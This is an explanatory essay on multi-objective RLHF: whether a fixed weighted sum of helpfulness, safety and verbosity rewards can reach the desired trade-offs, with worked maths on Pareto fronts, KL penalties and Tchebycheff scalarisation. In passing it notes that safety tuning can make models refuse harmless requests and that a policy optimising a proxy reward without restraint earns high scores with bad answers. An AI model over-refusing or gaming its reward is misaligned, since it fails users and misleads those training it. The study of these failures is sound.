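# Can a fixed weighted sum of helpfulness, safety and verbosity rewards express the trade-offs a language model needs?

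## What is mixed, and what it means to express a trade-off

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers apply it after the model has learned to predict text, and they nearly always want answers that are helpful, harmless and of a sensible length. They usually score each quality separately, multiply each score by a constant weight, add the results, and train the model to raise the total. Weighted sums have well-known limits in optimisation theory. It is less settled how much those limits matter for a language model, which is trained with the same reward weights on homework questions and dangerous ones.

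If someone asks for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, a good answer is correct (10,000), and safety hardly matters because almost no reply could hurt anybody. A paragraph about square numbers is worth including if the person adds "show me why", but it is clutter if they add "just the number". Most people who ask which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed want to avoid an accident, so a flat refusal fails them, and a two-line warning that names the products is about right. A longer answer with quantities and timings is worse, because the extra detail mainly helps someone who means to make the gas.

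The same tension arises in training. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how aggressive safety tuning can make a model refuse harmless requests, while tuning for usefulness can make it less safe.

### From comparisons to an objective

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model until it can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences, typically by asking a person which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Last, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it defines a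 probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, it sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A gap of 0 between the scores means even odds. A gap of 1 means y₁ should win about 73% of comparisons, and a gap of 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

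Only the gap between two responses' scores matters because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A helpfulness score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. The gap measures predicted agreement among judges. Nothing in the method makes a gap of 1 from a helpfulness reward model worth the same as a gap of 1 from a safety reward model, so somebody has to decide their relative worth.

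With a reward model in hand, the policy π trains on the objective

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the policy's own starting point. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π / π_ref) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The constant β scales the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy trained to maximise it without restraint ends up with high scores and bad answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, add that the penalty keeps the responses varied.

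This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper. The ideal policy gives each response the probability

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Suppose the reference model finds two responses equally likely and one scores a single point higher. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy produces the higher-scoring response about 7 times as often as the other. At β = 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. Small differences in reward can therefore largely determine which response the policy produces, so how developers combine the rewards matters a lot.

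### The sum

With helpfulness, safety and verbosity as the three qualities, the fixed linear mixture is

R(x, y) = w_h r_h(x, y) + w_s r_s(x, y) + w_v r_v(x, y).

Here r_h and r_s come from reward models, and r_v is a verbosity reward that scores how long or detailed the response is. In the simplest case, r_v is the number of tokens, the word-pieces a model reads and writes. Its weight w_v may be positive, to encourage detail, or negative, to discourage padding. The scores change with the prompt and the response, but the weights are the same for every prompt and response and stay fixed throughout training. This way of combining several objectives into one is called linear scalarisation.

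A fixed weighted sum expresses trade-offs as exchange rates between the rewards, set once and applied to every prompt. Suppose w_h = 1, w_s = 2 and w_v = −0.005 per token. Then 200 extra tokens cancel a one-point gain in helpfulness, and half a point of safety makes up for a one-point loss. The same rates apply to the odd numbers, the cleaners and a request to draft a wedding speech.

Weighted sums are attractive mostly for practical reasons. A reinforcement learning algorithm needs one number per response, and the sum supplies it. Zhou and colleagues observe that most multi-objective pipelines use linear scalarisation because it lets developers reuse the standard RLHF machinery, with R in place of r. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective learning, likewise attributes the popularity of weighted sums to their simplicity. There is also little to tune, because doubling all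 three weights has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, so the three weights and β amount to three independent settings.

Developers still use weighted sums of rewards, although post-training has changed since the early form of RLHF. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers add up scores for those tasks too, for instance for accuracy, correct format and length. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) says that multi-objective RLHF merges its reward models by linear scalarisation, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) still calls a sum with prescribed weights a standard approach.

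### The Pareto front

No policy is best at everything, so to compare policies we need a definition of "best" that does not assume the weights. Here are four policies with invented average scores over many prompts.

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

B beats D on both scores, so nobody who cares about these two scores should choose D. None of A, B and C beats another on both, because switching between any two of them improves one score and worsens the other. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal definitions. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and not identical to it, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available outcome dominates. If the table lists every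 available policy, the front is A, B and C.

Not all papers use "Pareto front" in this sense. Zhou and colleagues use it for the family of policies obtained by maximising the weighted sum for each possible set of weights. They call the trained approximation, which has one model for each setting of the weights, an empirical front. Their family matches the set of undominated outcomes only if every undominated outcome is the best one under some set of weights. In the table, B is undominated but is never the best. For any positive weights on helpfulness and safety that add up to 1, either A or C scores at least 5.5, while B scores 5.

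### Four questions under one complaint

Papers that criticise fixed weights often move between several complaints as if they were one. Lu and colleagues, for example, list in a single paragraph that static weights miss parts of the Pareto front and that they waste effort on objectives the model has already mastered. The geometry of what is attainable is behind the missed outcomes, and the wasted effort comes from how training proceeds. It helps to separate four questions:

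1. Can some choice of weights reach every Pareto-optimal average?
2. Does the sum rank individual responses correctly?
3. Does one set of weights suit every prompt?
4. Does training with the stated weights produce the balance the developer intended?

The question about averages is the only one mathematics can settle. Lu and colleagues write that fixed weights "provably" fail on non-convex fronts, which have a dent like the one at B, and *GraphAllocBench* calls weighted sums ineffective there. Whether language models have such fronts depends on whether the set of averages that policies can reach is convex.

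Good average scores can hide bad individual responses. Suppose a detailed recipe for the poisonous gas scores 9 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, and the short warning scores 4 and 1. With both weights at 1, the recipe has the higher total, 6 to 5. Raising the safety weight to 2 puts the warning ahead, 6 to 3. But a recipe that scored 13 for helpfulness would be ahead again, because in a sum enough of one quality always makes up for a shortage of another. Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, lists rules that behave differently, including safety gates that override everything else, strict orders of priority, and products of scores, in which one very low factor lowers the whole result.

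Critics who doubt that one set of weights suits every prompt tend to have different kinds of variation in mind. Paunova objects that fixed weights assume a single correct trade-off although deployments differ; a bank's customer service bot and a novelist's assistant should not behave the same way. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point more formally: training on one fixed scalarisation helps when the objective is stable, but reduces flexibility when the proper weights vary across contexts or over time. A developer can handle different deployments by training two models with two sets of weights, but this does not help a single assistant that gets the odd-numbers question and then, a minute later, the cleaners question.

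The gap between stated weights and results comes from training mechanics, and the evidence for this is experimental. A reward influences the policy only through how its scores differ between responses, so its effective weight depends on how much those scores vary as well as on the weight the developer set. *Two is better than one* (2026) used one reward that ran from 0 to 1 and a second on a different numerical scale. When the researchers combined the two before normalising, the second reward dominated the gradient, the signal that updates the model, by roughly a factor of ten.

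Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found that adding rewards together before rescaling them can hide how much better one response is than another. They studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt, adds up each one's rewards, and rescales the totals within the group. With two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses, totals of 0 and 1 give the same training signal as totals of 0 and 2, although the better response passed one test in the first case and both in the second. They propose rescaling each reward separately before adding them. They also report that changing the weights does not always change behaviour as intended. If one objective is much easier than the rest, training tends to raise the score on that objective more or less regardless of the weights.

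It can be unclear what a weight is meant to express. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) considers rewards that rise and fall together, as length and accuracy did in its tool-use experiments. The variation that two such rewards share enters the sum twice. Whether a weight of 0.3 on length then counts for too much depends on what the weight is meant to apply to. If it applies to the raw length score, no correction is needed. If it applies only to the part of length that does not move with accuracy, the plain sum gives length too much influence. The paper mentions a third reading, in which the weight sets how closely the total tracks each reward, but does not pursue it. Correcting for the overlap can also cause problems. With weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the paper's correction turns the lighter weight negative once the correlation passes 0.55.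 In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the reward with the lighter weight, for format, fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. With three or four rewards, the method did raise the reward during training, but accuracy on held-out tasks did not improve.

A weighted sum can express a trade-off under one of the four answers but not under another. A developer might adjust w_v until responses average 250 tokens, as planned, but find that a greeting and a proof both get 250. A dent in the Pareto front doesn't matter to a developer who wants a point elsewhere on it. And a sum that ranks every pair of responses correctly can still produce a lopsided model if one score varies so widely that the others barely affect the updates.

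### "Too rigid"

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case against fixed weights for language models in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They call fixed coefficients "too rigid for complex application scenarios". A prompt that could easily trigger an unsafe response, they argue, calls for a large weight on safety, while a request for help with mathematics calls for weight on helpfulness, since safety is less relevant there. So their reward model, ArmoRM, computes its weights from the prompt. Their argument is about prompts, the third question on the list, and the examples alone do not establish it. The paper's main results table compares the finished model with other reward models, not with the same model using constant weights.

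A fairly strong reply to the mathematics example is that the safety score already depends on the prompt. If every candidate answer about odd numbers is harmless, and the safety model scores them all within 0.1 of each other, then a safety weight of 2 changes the difference between their totals by at most 0.2. The ranking then depends on helpfulness, with no change to the safety weight. This works only if the safety model returns near-equal scores for harmless answers, and it also depends on the training algorithm. Olaleye and colleagues show that rescaling each reward separately within a group, the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, gives a reward more weight on prompts where it varies little. A trivial difference in safety between two correct answers could then count for as much as a real difference in helpfulness.

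If a fixed weight is too rigid for any of the three rewards, it is most likely too rigid for verbosity. Responses differ in length on nearly every prompt, so the verbosity weight w_v nearly always affects their relative scores. It also penalizes length at the same rate whether the user asked for a detailed explanation or the extra text is clutter. Length affects the other scores too, since Wang and colleagues found that most of their reward objectives were highly correlated with verbosity.

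## Theory: which average trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

The "provable" failure that Lu, Wang and colleagues describe is real for the table above, where B sits in a dent in the front and a developer who wanted it would need something other than a weighted sum. The failure doesn't carry over to a language model that samples its responses, because such a model can follow a class of policies that the table leaves out.

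### Why a dent defeats a weighted sum

Suppose each policy is plotted as a point, with average helpfulness on the horizontal axis and average safety on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Raising the total moves the line up and to the right, and the last policy it touches is the one the weighted sum ranks first. A policy in a dent, below the straight segment joining two other policies, never ranks first, because at least one of those two has a higher total whatever the weights.

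If the set of attainable averages is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, then every Pareto-optimal point maximizes the weighted sum for some choice of weights. To see why, take a Pareto-optimal point v and the region of points that are better than v on every objective. This region is convex, and it contains no attainable points because v is Pareto-optimal. A straight line (a plane, with three objectives) can always separate two convex sets that do not overlap. The line must pass through v, because v is attainable and the better region comes arbitrarily close to it. The slope of the line gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because otherwise some points far out in the better region would fall on the wrong side of the line. With these weights, no attainable point has a higher total than v.

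*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the problem of dents with a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three sites. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has both in smaller quantities. An owner with customers for both minerals might prefer the third site even if, at every pair of prices per kilo, one of the other two would earn more, and no weighted sum describes that preference.

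The same survey shows that the problem is narrow. In another example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). If it has to pick one action and stick to it, the third is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum selects it. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the first two averages (1.5, 1.5), which is better than (1, 1) on both rewards. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants a set of policies to choose from needs the full Pareto front only if the designer's preferences may be non-linear and the policies must be deterministic. Otherwise, the policies that maximize weighted sums, together with random mixtures of them, are enough. However, the survey mentions decisions where tossing a coin would be inappropriate, such as choosing a patient's treatment.

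### Policies that mix

A policy that behaves like A half the time and like C the other half averages 5.5 on both helpfulness and safety. It beats B on both, so once such mixtures are available, B is no longer Pareto-optimal and the frontier between A and C is a straight line.

For a language model the general proof takes a few lines. Treat a whole response as a single choice. The average reward on a prompt x is the sum of π(y | x) r(x, y) over all responses y, which is linear in the probabilities. Now take two policies π₁ and π₂ and any share α between 0 and 1, and define

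π_α(y | x) = (1 − α) π₁(y | x) + α π₂(y | x).

On every reward, the average of π_α lies a fraction α of the way from the average of π₁ to the average of π₂. The set of attainable averages is therefore convex, because it contains the segment between any two of its points. This also holds for a language model that writes one token at a time, since any distribution over whole responses can be broken down into probabilities for each next token. In practice, the first few tokens would set the style for the rest of the response.

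Tasks with many steps are harder to analyze because changing the policy in one situation also changes which situations come up later. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the attainable set is still convex when there are finitely many situations and actions, later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the policy picks actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the current situation. Therefore, any policy that is best under strictly positive weights is Pareto-optimal, and every Pareto-optimal average is best under some nonnegative weights that are not all zero.

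This result is less of a break with older work than Lu, Herman and Yu suggest. They present it as correcting a belief, held for more than a decade, that the attainable set has an irregular shape, and they cite the survey by Roijers and colleagues as one source of that belief. But they acknowledge that Feinberg and Shwartz proved convexity in 1995 for policies that may change over time, and they show that their own result also follows from work on constrained decision problems that goes back to the 1980s. The survey itself credits Wakuta with a similar 1999 result for policies that randomise. Because several routes lead to the same theorem, it is very unlikely to be wrong.

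The result also justifies Zhou and colleagues' definition of the Pareto front when policies can be mixed freely. In that case, the policies that maximize some weighted sum are the same as the undominated policies, except for ties when a weight is zero.

The same argument applies to verbosity, although more of it isn't always better, because every point on the edge of a convex set has a separating line if the weights may also be negative. If a developer wants responses to average 250 tokens and be as helpful as possible at that average, the target is a point on the edge, so some verbosity weight, positive or negative, gives it the highest weighted sum.

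All of this concerns average scores, so it doesn't address objections to individual responses. For example, someone may find a safety average of 5.5 unacceptable if half the responses score 2 and half score 9.

### Almost every weight picks a corner

Weights that make a trade-off optimal can still be useless for finding it, because other trade-offs may score equally well. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the attainable set for stochastic policies in a finite problem is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. A weighted sum reaches its maximum at a single corner of this shape, unless the weights give every point on a side the same score. The corners are deterministic policies, and every other point on the front requires some randomness.

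The running example of Lu, Herman and Yu has two situations, two actions and two objectives. Working through their numbers gives three corners on the front, with values (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) for an agent that starts in the first situation. Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second. The weighted sum is highest at the first corner when w is below 1/6, at the second when w is between 1/6 and 1/2, and at the third when w is above 1/2.

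The points between the corners make up nearly the whole front, but they maximize the weighted sum only when the weight is exactly 1/6 or exactly 1/2. Suppose a developer wants (9.5, 5), halfway between the second and third corners. The right weight is 0.5, but at that weight every point on that side has the same total, so training may end at any of them. At 0.49 or 0.51 it ends at a corner. Lu, Herman and Yu attribute poor coverage of the front to this problem and to most algorithms' bias toward deterministic policies, whereas others had attributed it to the front's shape.

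Qiu and colleagues reach the same conclusion with an even smaller example, in which one action earns (0.2, 0.8) and the other earns (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two totals 0.5. With any other weights, maximising the sum means always taking the same action. They therefore call linear scalarisation less controllable, even though it covers the whole Pareto front for stochastic policies. For deterministic policies, they show that a Pareto-optimal policy may not be best under any weights.

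Both problems are probably milder for a language model than these examples suggest, because it chooses a response separately for each of thousands of prompts. Suppose that each of 1,000 prompts has two good candidate responses, one more helpful and one safer, and that the exchange rate between helpfulness and safety differs from prompt to prompt. As the weight on helpfulness rises, the preferred response flips on one prompt after another, and each flip moves the average by a thousandth of the gap between that prompt's two responses. The corners are then so close together that the front is smooth for practical purposes, even if the policy never randomises. Large jumps remain where many prompts have nearly the same exchange rate.

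### What the KL penalty changes

As a remedy, Lu, Herman and Yu propose adding a strongly concave term to every objective. A function of the policy's probabilities is strongly concave if a mixture of two different distributions always scores higher than the average of their scores, by at least a margin that grows with the distance between them. This term breaks ties along a flat side, because one mixture now scores higher than all the others. It also bends the flat sides outward, so a small tilt of the line moves the best point a small distance instead of all the way to the next corner. They prove that each setting of the weights then has exactly one best average, that this average moves continuously as the weights change, and that every Pareto-optimal point of the modified problem is best under some weights.

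Their term is the entropy of the policy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Rewarding entropy is equivalent, up to a constant, to applying a KL penalty against a reference that gives every response equal probability. RLHF already applies a KL penalty, with a language model as the reference, and this penalty also happens to fix the weighted sum.

Suppose two responses have rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference model gives them equal probability. With weight w on the first reward and 1 − w on the second, the formula for the ideal policy gives the first response probability σ((2w − 1)/β). The probabilities of the first response are as follows.

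| Weight w | No penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Without the penalty, the choice jumps from one response to the other at w = 0.5. With β = 0.1, the probability of each response changes smoothly with w, so a developer who wants the first response three times out of four can set w to about 0.555.

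The last column shows how a strong penalty narrows the range of trade-offs. At β = 1, the policy produces the first response only 73% of the time, even when the second reward has no weight. The developer can recover the rest of the range by raising both weights, but that amounts to lowering β. Lu, Herman and Yu found the same drawback when they trained a simulated one-legged robot with four strengths of the entropy term, from 0.02 to 0.8. A stronger term made training faster and steadier, but final performance fell at 0.8.

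The penalty also slightly lowers the average rewards that the weights can reach. Suppose there is a third response with rewards (0.2, 0.2), which is worse on both rewards than an even mix of the other two, and the reference policy gives all three equal probability. At β = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the ideal policy still produces the third response about 2.4% of the time, and the average of each reward is about 0.493 instead of 0.5. So varying the weights reaches the whole front of the penalised problem, but that front lies slightly inside the front for rewards alone. The gap shrinks as β falls, but the averages then jump more sharply as the weights change.

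### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced outcomes

In the column for β = 0.1, most of the movement happens between 0.4 and 0.6. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) study this unevenness in *SURF* and offer a way to correct it. They begin with a proposition about reachability, which assumes that the policies can be re-described, one to one, so that every objective is strongly convex. (They minimise losses, so convex for them corresponds to concave here.) Each choice of weights then has a single, Pareto-optimal solution, and every Pareto-optimal point is the solution for some weights.

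Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty satisfies the assumption if the policy visits every situation with at least some minimum probability. The equivalent description lists how often the policy takes each action in each situation, whereas the ordinary description lists the probability of each action given the situation. Each objective includes the KL penalty, so the trade-off is between r₁ minus the penalty and r₂ minus the penalty. Since the weights add up to 1, the weighted sum is w r₁ + (1 − w) r₂ minus a single penalty, which is the usual RLHF objective with a fixed linear mixture of rewards.

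Jiang and colleagues then work out how fast the outcome moves along the front as w changes. For a single prompt, the speed is

(1/β) × √(w² + (1 − w)²) × Var(r₁ − r₂),

where the variance is taken over the policy's own responses. The square root only varies between about 0.71 and 1, so the variance matters most. It is large while the policy is still undecided between responses that earn different rewards, and it collapses once the policy has settled on one kind. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, the outcome moves about 13 times as fast at w = 0.5 as at w = 0.7, and about 580 times as fast as at w = 0.9. If a developer tries eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, eight of them produce the first response less than 2% or more than 98% of the time. It would be easy to look at those results and decide that the trade-offs in between do not exist.

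SURF corrects the spacing by measuring it repeatedly. It starts with evenly spaced weights and trains a policy at each for a while. It measures the distances between neighbouring outcomes and adds them up to estimate how far along the front each weight's outcome lies. It then picks new weights that should divide the front into equal lengths, moves the current weights part of the way towards them, and continues training from the existing policies. It still uses a weighted sum and the same training algorithm.

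Evenly spaced weights produce more unevenly spaced outcomes in some tasks than in others. In a standard test problem that trades the value of treasure collected by a submarine against travel time, the largest gap between neighbouring outcomes was 17 times the smallest, and SURF reduced this ratio to 1.45. In a second problem, which trades fishing against collecting wood, the ratio was only 1.75 with evenly spaced weights, and SURF reduced it to 1.12.

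The language-model experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to summarise Reddit posts. One reward model scored the summary's quality and another its faithfulness to the post. Jiang and colleagues froze the language model and trained adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, with β = 0.05. After a shared warm-up at w = 0.5, they trained a model at each of six weights for 12 more passes. SURF kept the two extreme weights, 0 and 1, and moved the four in between. A third method, rewarded soup, averaged the adapter parameters of the two extreme models in different proportions, without further training.

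| Measure | Averaged parameters | Evenly spaced weights | SURF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.75 | 3.76 | 4.03 |
| Variation in gap size (lower is better) | 1.69 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest gap ÷ smallest gap (lower is better) | 161 | 5.9 | 2.9 |

Hypervolume is the area of outcomes that at least one of the six models matches or beats, measured from a fixed reference point. Variation in gap size is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. These scores include the KL penalty, but the pattern is nearly the same on rewards alone, where hypervolume rises from 4.00 to 4.24 and variation falls from 0.65 to 0.29.

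The more even spacing is the best supported of these results. The gain in hypervolume is smaller than the standard deviation across the ten evaluation batches (0.31 for even weights and 0.35 for SURF). SURF's ratio of largest to smallest gap has a standard deviation of 5.35, which is larger than the ratio itself. These deviations come from scoring different batches of 64 prompts, so they don't measure how much retraining the models would change the results.

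The experiment compares ways of choosing weights with one another, so it also doesn't test which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach. Jiang and colleagues left out a measure of distance from the true front because constructing that front was impractical. The experiment doesn't examine verbosity either, since they kept every summary between 16 and 32 tokens. It does show that a weighted sum with a KL penalty can give a real language model a range of intermediate trade-offs, and that the choice of weights strongly affects which ones appear.

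### Tchebycheff scalarisation

The best-known alternative for dented fronts is Tchebycheff scalarisation. It takes the best attainable value of each objective as a target and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

minimise max over i of λᵢ (Vᵢ* − Vᵢ).

Vᵢ is the policy's average on objective i, Vᵢ* is the highest average that any policy can reach on that objective alone, and λᵢ is the weight. In the table from the previous section, both targets are 9. A falls short by 0 and 7, C by 7 and 0, B by 4 and 4, and D by 5 and 5. With equal weights of 0.5, the worst weighted shortfall is 3.5 for A and C, 2 for B, and 2.5 for D. B is chosen because its worst shortfall is the smallest, although no choice of weights would give it the highest weighted sum.

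Jiang and colleagues ran both methods on two artificial fronts with a dent along their whole length. With 16 evenly spaced weights, the linear sum found only the two end points of each front, while the Tchebycheff version found 16 different outcomes. Weighted sums clearly fail on fronts of this kind, where the optimiser has to pick a single point on a curve and cannot mix points.

Lu, Herman and Yu point out that this advantage in coverage disappears for policies that can mix actions. Qiu and colleagues argue that Tchebycheff weights still give better control. In their example, two actions have rewards (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Without any KL penalty, a Tchebycheff weight of 0.3 on the first reward leads to a policy that takes the second action 30% of the time, and every other proportion has its own weight.

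The Tchebycheff formula may select a policy that is only weakly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy beats it on every objective at once, but another could improve one objective without worsening the others. Roijers and colleagues avoid this by adding a very small multiple of the total weighted shortfall. They also show that the formula works only on averages or totals. With a target of (3, 3) and equal weights, two steps with rewards (0, 3) and (3, 0) add up to (3, 3) and have no shortfall. Scored separately, the steps each get −1.515, for a total of −3.03. An ordinary RLHF algorithm uses a separate score for each response, so a developer can't simply replace the weighted sum with the Tchebycheff formula.

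Qiu and colleagues avoid this by reformulating the problem. Their algorithm trains the policy on a weighted sum, shifts weight towards the objective with the largest weighted shortfall from its target, and repeats. It also trains a separate policy for each reward to estimate the targets. The policy still maximises a weighted sum at every step, and only the weights change, as in methods that adjust reward weights during training. For RLHF, these extra steps probably add little coverage or control, because the KL penalty already makes outcomes change gradually as the weights change.

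### Where the convexity result stops

The proofs assume that every policy is available, but a network with a limited number of parameters can't represent them all. It might be able to behave like A, B or C and still be unable to switch at random between A and C, in which case the dent comes back. Hu and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of limit in multi-task learning, where one model makes several kinds of prediction and is trained to minimise a weighted sum of the errors. They found that for linear models with too few parameters, the attainable set consists of several surfaces and weighted sums generally miss part of the front, especially the balanced trade-offs. Unlike their models, which return a fixed prediction for each input, a language model returns a distribution over responses, which gives it a way to fill dents. How much of their result applies to language models is an open question.

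Averaging the parameters of two networks produces a third network, whose outcomes need not lie anywhere near the segment between those of the first two, as the poor score for averaged parameters in the SURF experiment illustrates. A developer can always mix the behaviour of two models instead, by keeping both and sending each request to one of them at random. This fills every dent in the range of achievable average scores, whatever the capacity of the networks, but it requires running two models. B is therefore never worth having for someone who cares only about average scores and doesn't object to the randomness, because sending half the requests to A and half to C gives better averages on both rewards.

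A second gap between the theorem and practice is that the theorem assumes the exact maximiser of the weighted sum, which training may not find. Training improves a policy in small steps until the budget runs out, and it can get stuck at a policy that no small change improves. The result also depends on random starting conditions. Lu, Herman and Yu trained each method five times on four simulated robot tasks, and the results of a rival linear method varied much more from run to run than those of their own method with the entropy term. Liu and colleagues found that an easy objective tends to improve more or less regardless of its weight. This is also a failure of training, and it would occur even if the front were convex.

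Running a model at temperature zero, as some developers do, can undo the benefit of the KL penalty, because the model then always writes the most probable next token. In the two-response example, a policy trained at w = 0.6 would produce the first response 88% of the time when sampled and 100% at temperature zero. The jump at w = 0.5 therefore returns, at least on prompts where the model splits its probability between two responses.

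Lu, Wang and colleagues are right that fixed weights provably fail on non-convex fronts, but policies that can mix freely never have such fronts. *GraphAllocBench* states that weighted sums are ineffective on non-convex fronts, and the same condition applies. Neither claim proves that fixed weights fail for language models. The more careful claims do hold: the one by Roijers and colleagues about deterministic policies, the one by Hu and colleagues about small linear models, and the one by Qiu and colleagues about poor control, which holds for training without a KL penalty.

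Whether the weights can reach a particular trade-off has to be tested for a real network, which has limited size and is trained imperfectly. If a sweep of weights leaves a gap in the front, the cause could be a true dent, unfinished training or steps that are too coarse. Coarse steps take the least compute to rule out, by training a few more models at weights between those on either side of the gap.

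## Theory: what a weighted sum cannot say about one response or one prompt

By choosing at random between very different answers, a model can achieve any weighted average of their scores, but each person reads only one answer. If someone asks which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas and gets the recipe, refusing the next person does not make the first person any safer.

### A compromise that no weights rank first

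Suppose a model has three possible answers to the cleaners question, A, B and C, each scored between 0 and 1 on every quality. The letters here stand for single answers rather than policies.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A, the full recipe | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B, a warning that names the products | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C, a flat refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, B's total is higher than A's only when w is below 0.556, and higher than C's only when w is above 0.571. No weight meets both conditions, so B never comes first. It comes closest at w = 0.5625, where A and C both total 0.55 and B totals 0.544.

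The KL penalty makes the averages change smoothly, but it doesn't make B the most likely answer. If the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and β is 0.05, the ideal policy gives B at most 31% of the time, whatever the weight. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces that maximum to 21%, although a lower β normally concentrates a policy on the answer the developer wants. B can still be the usual answer if the reference model already gives it a much higher probability than the others, because a shortfall of 0.006 is small, but the reward then slightly lowers B's share.

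The example depends on which replies the model can write. If it could also write a slightly more helpful warning, at (0.55, 0.6), any w between 0.54 and 0.58 would rank that warning first. A language model can word a reply in many ways, so the best available compromise may often lie just outside the dent. How often it does depends on the actual reward models and prompts, and can't be derived from the algebra.

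### The utility of averages and the average of utilities

A model that gives A to 44% of people and C to the other 56% averages 0.508 on helpfulness and 0.604 on safety. It beats B on both averages, but every answer it gives is either unsafe or of little use.

We can describe a preference for B with a utility function u, which turns a pair of scores into one number for how good an outcome is. Let u be the product of the two scores. We can apply u to a policy in two ways. The utility of averages, u(E[r]), averages each score across answers and then multiplies the averages. The average of utilities, E[u(r)], multiplies the two scores of each answer and then averages the products.

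| | Always B | A 44% of the time, C 56% |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of averages | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| Average of utilities | 0.300 | 0.152 |

The mixture scores slightly higher than B on the first measure but only about half as high on the second. When u is a weighted sum, the two measures always agree, so no choice of weights can express a preference for B's consistency.

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call the two measures scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) illustrates them with a commuter. The average journey matters if the employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, but every journey has to be on time if the employer fines each late arrival. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives a general reason for non-linear utility, which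 is that someone may need at least a minimum on every objective.

The right measure depends on who bears the results. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) recommends the utility of averages when a policy runs many times and the average return determines how well off the agent is, and the average of utilities when a single run matters. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives investments as an example of the first case and cancer detection as an example of the second. Roijers and colleagues add that the second case may also include a policy that runs many times, if each run is for a different user and nothing accumulates. Tossing a coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3) gives an average of (1.5, 1.5), which beats a steady (1, 1), but the product of the two rewards is zero on every toss.

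A chatbot's answers mostly go to different people, so the average of utilities is usually the better measure of helpfulness and safety. Length affects both the company that runs the model and the reader. The company pays for the total number of tokens, so a short answer to one person offsets a long answer to another, and a constant penalty per token expresses that cost correctly. But a short answer to one reader doesn't make up for the time another reader spent on padding.

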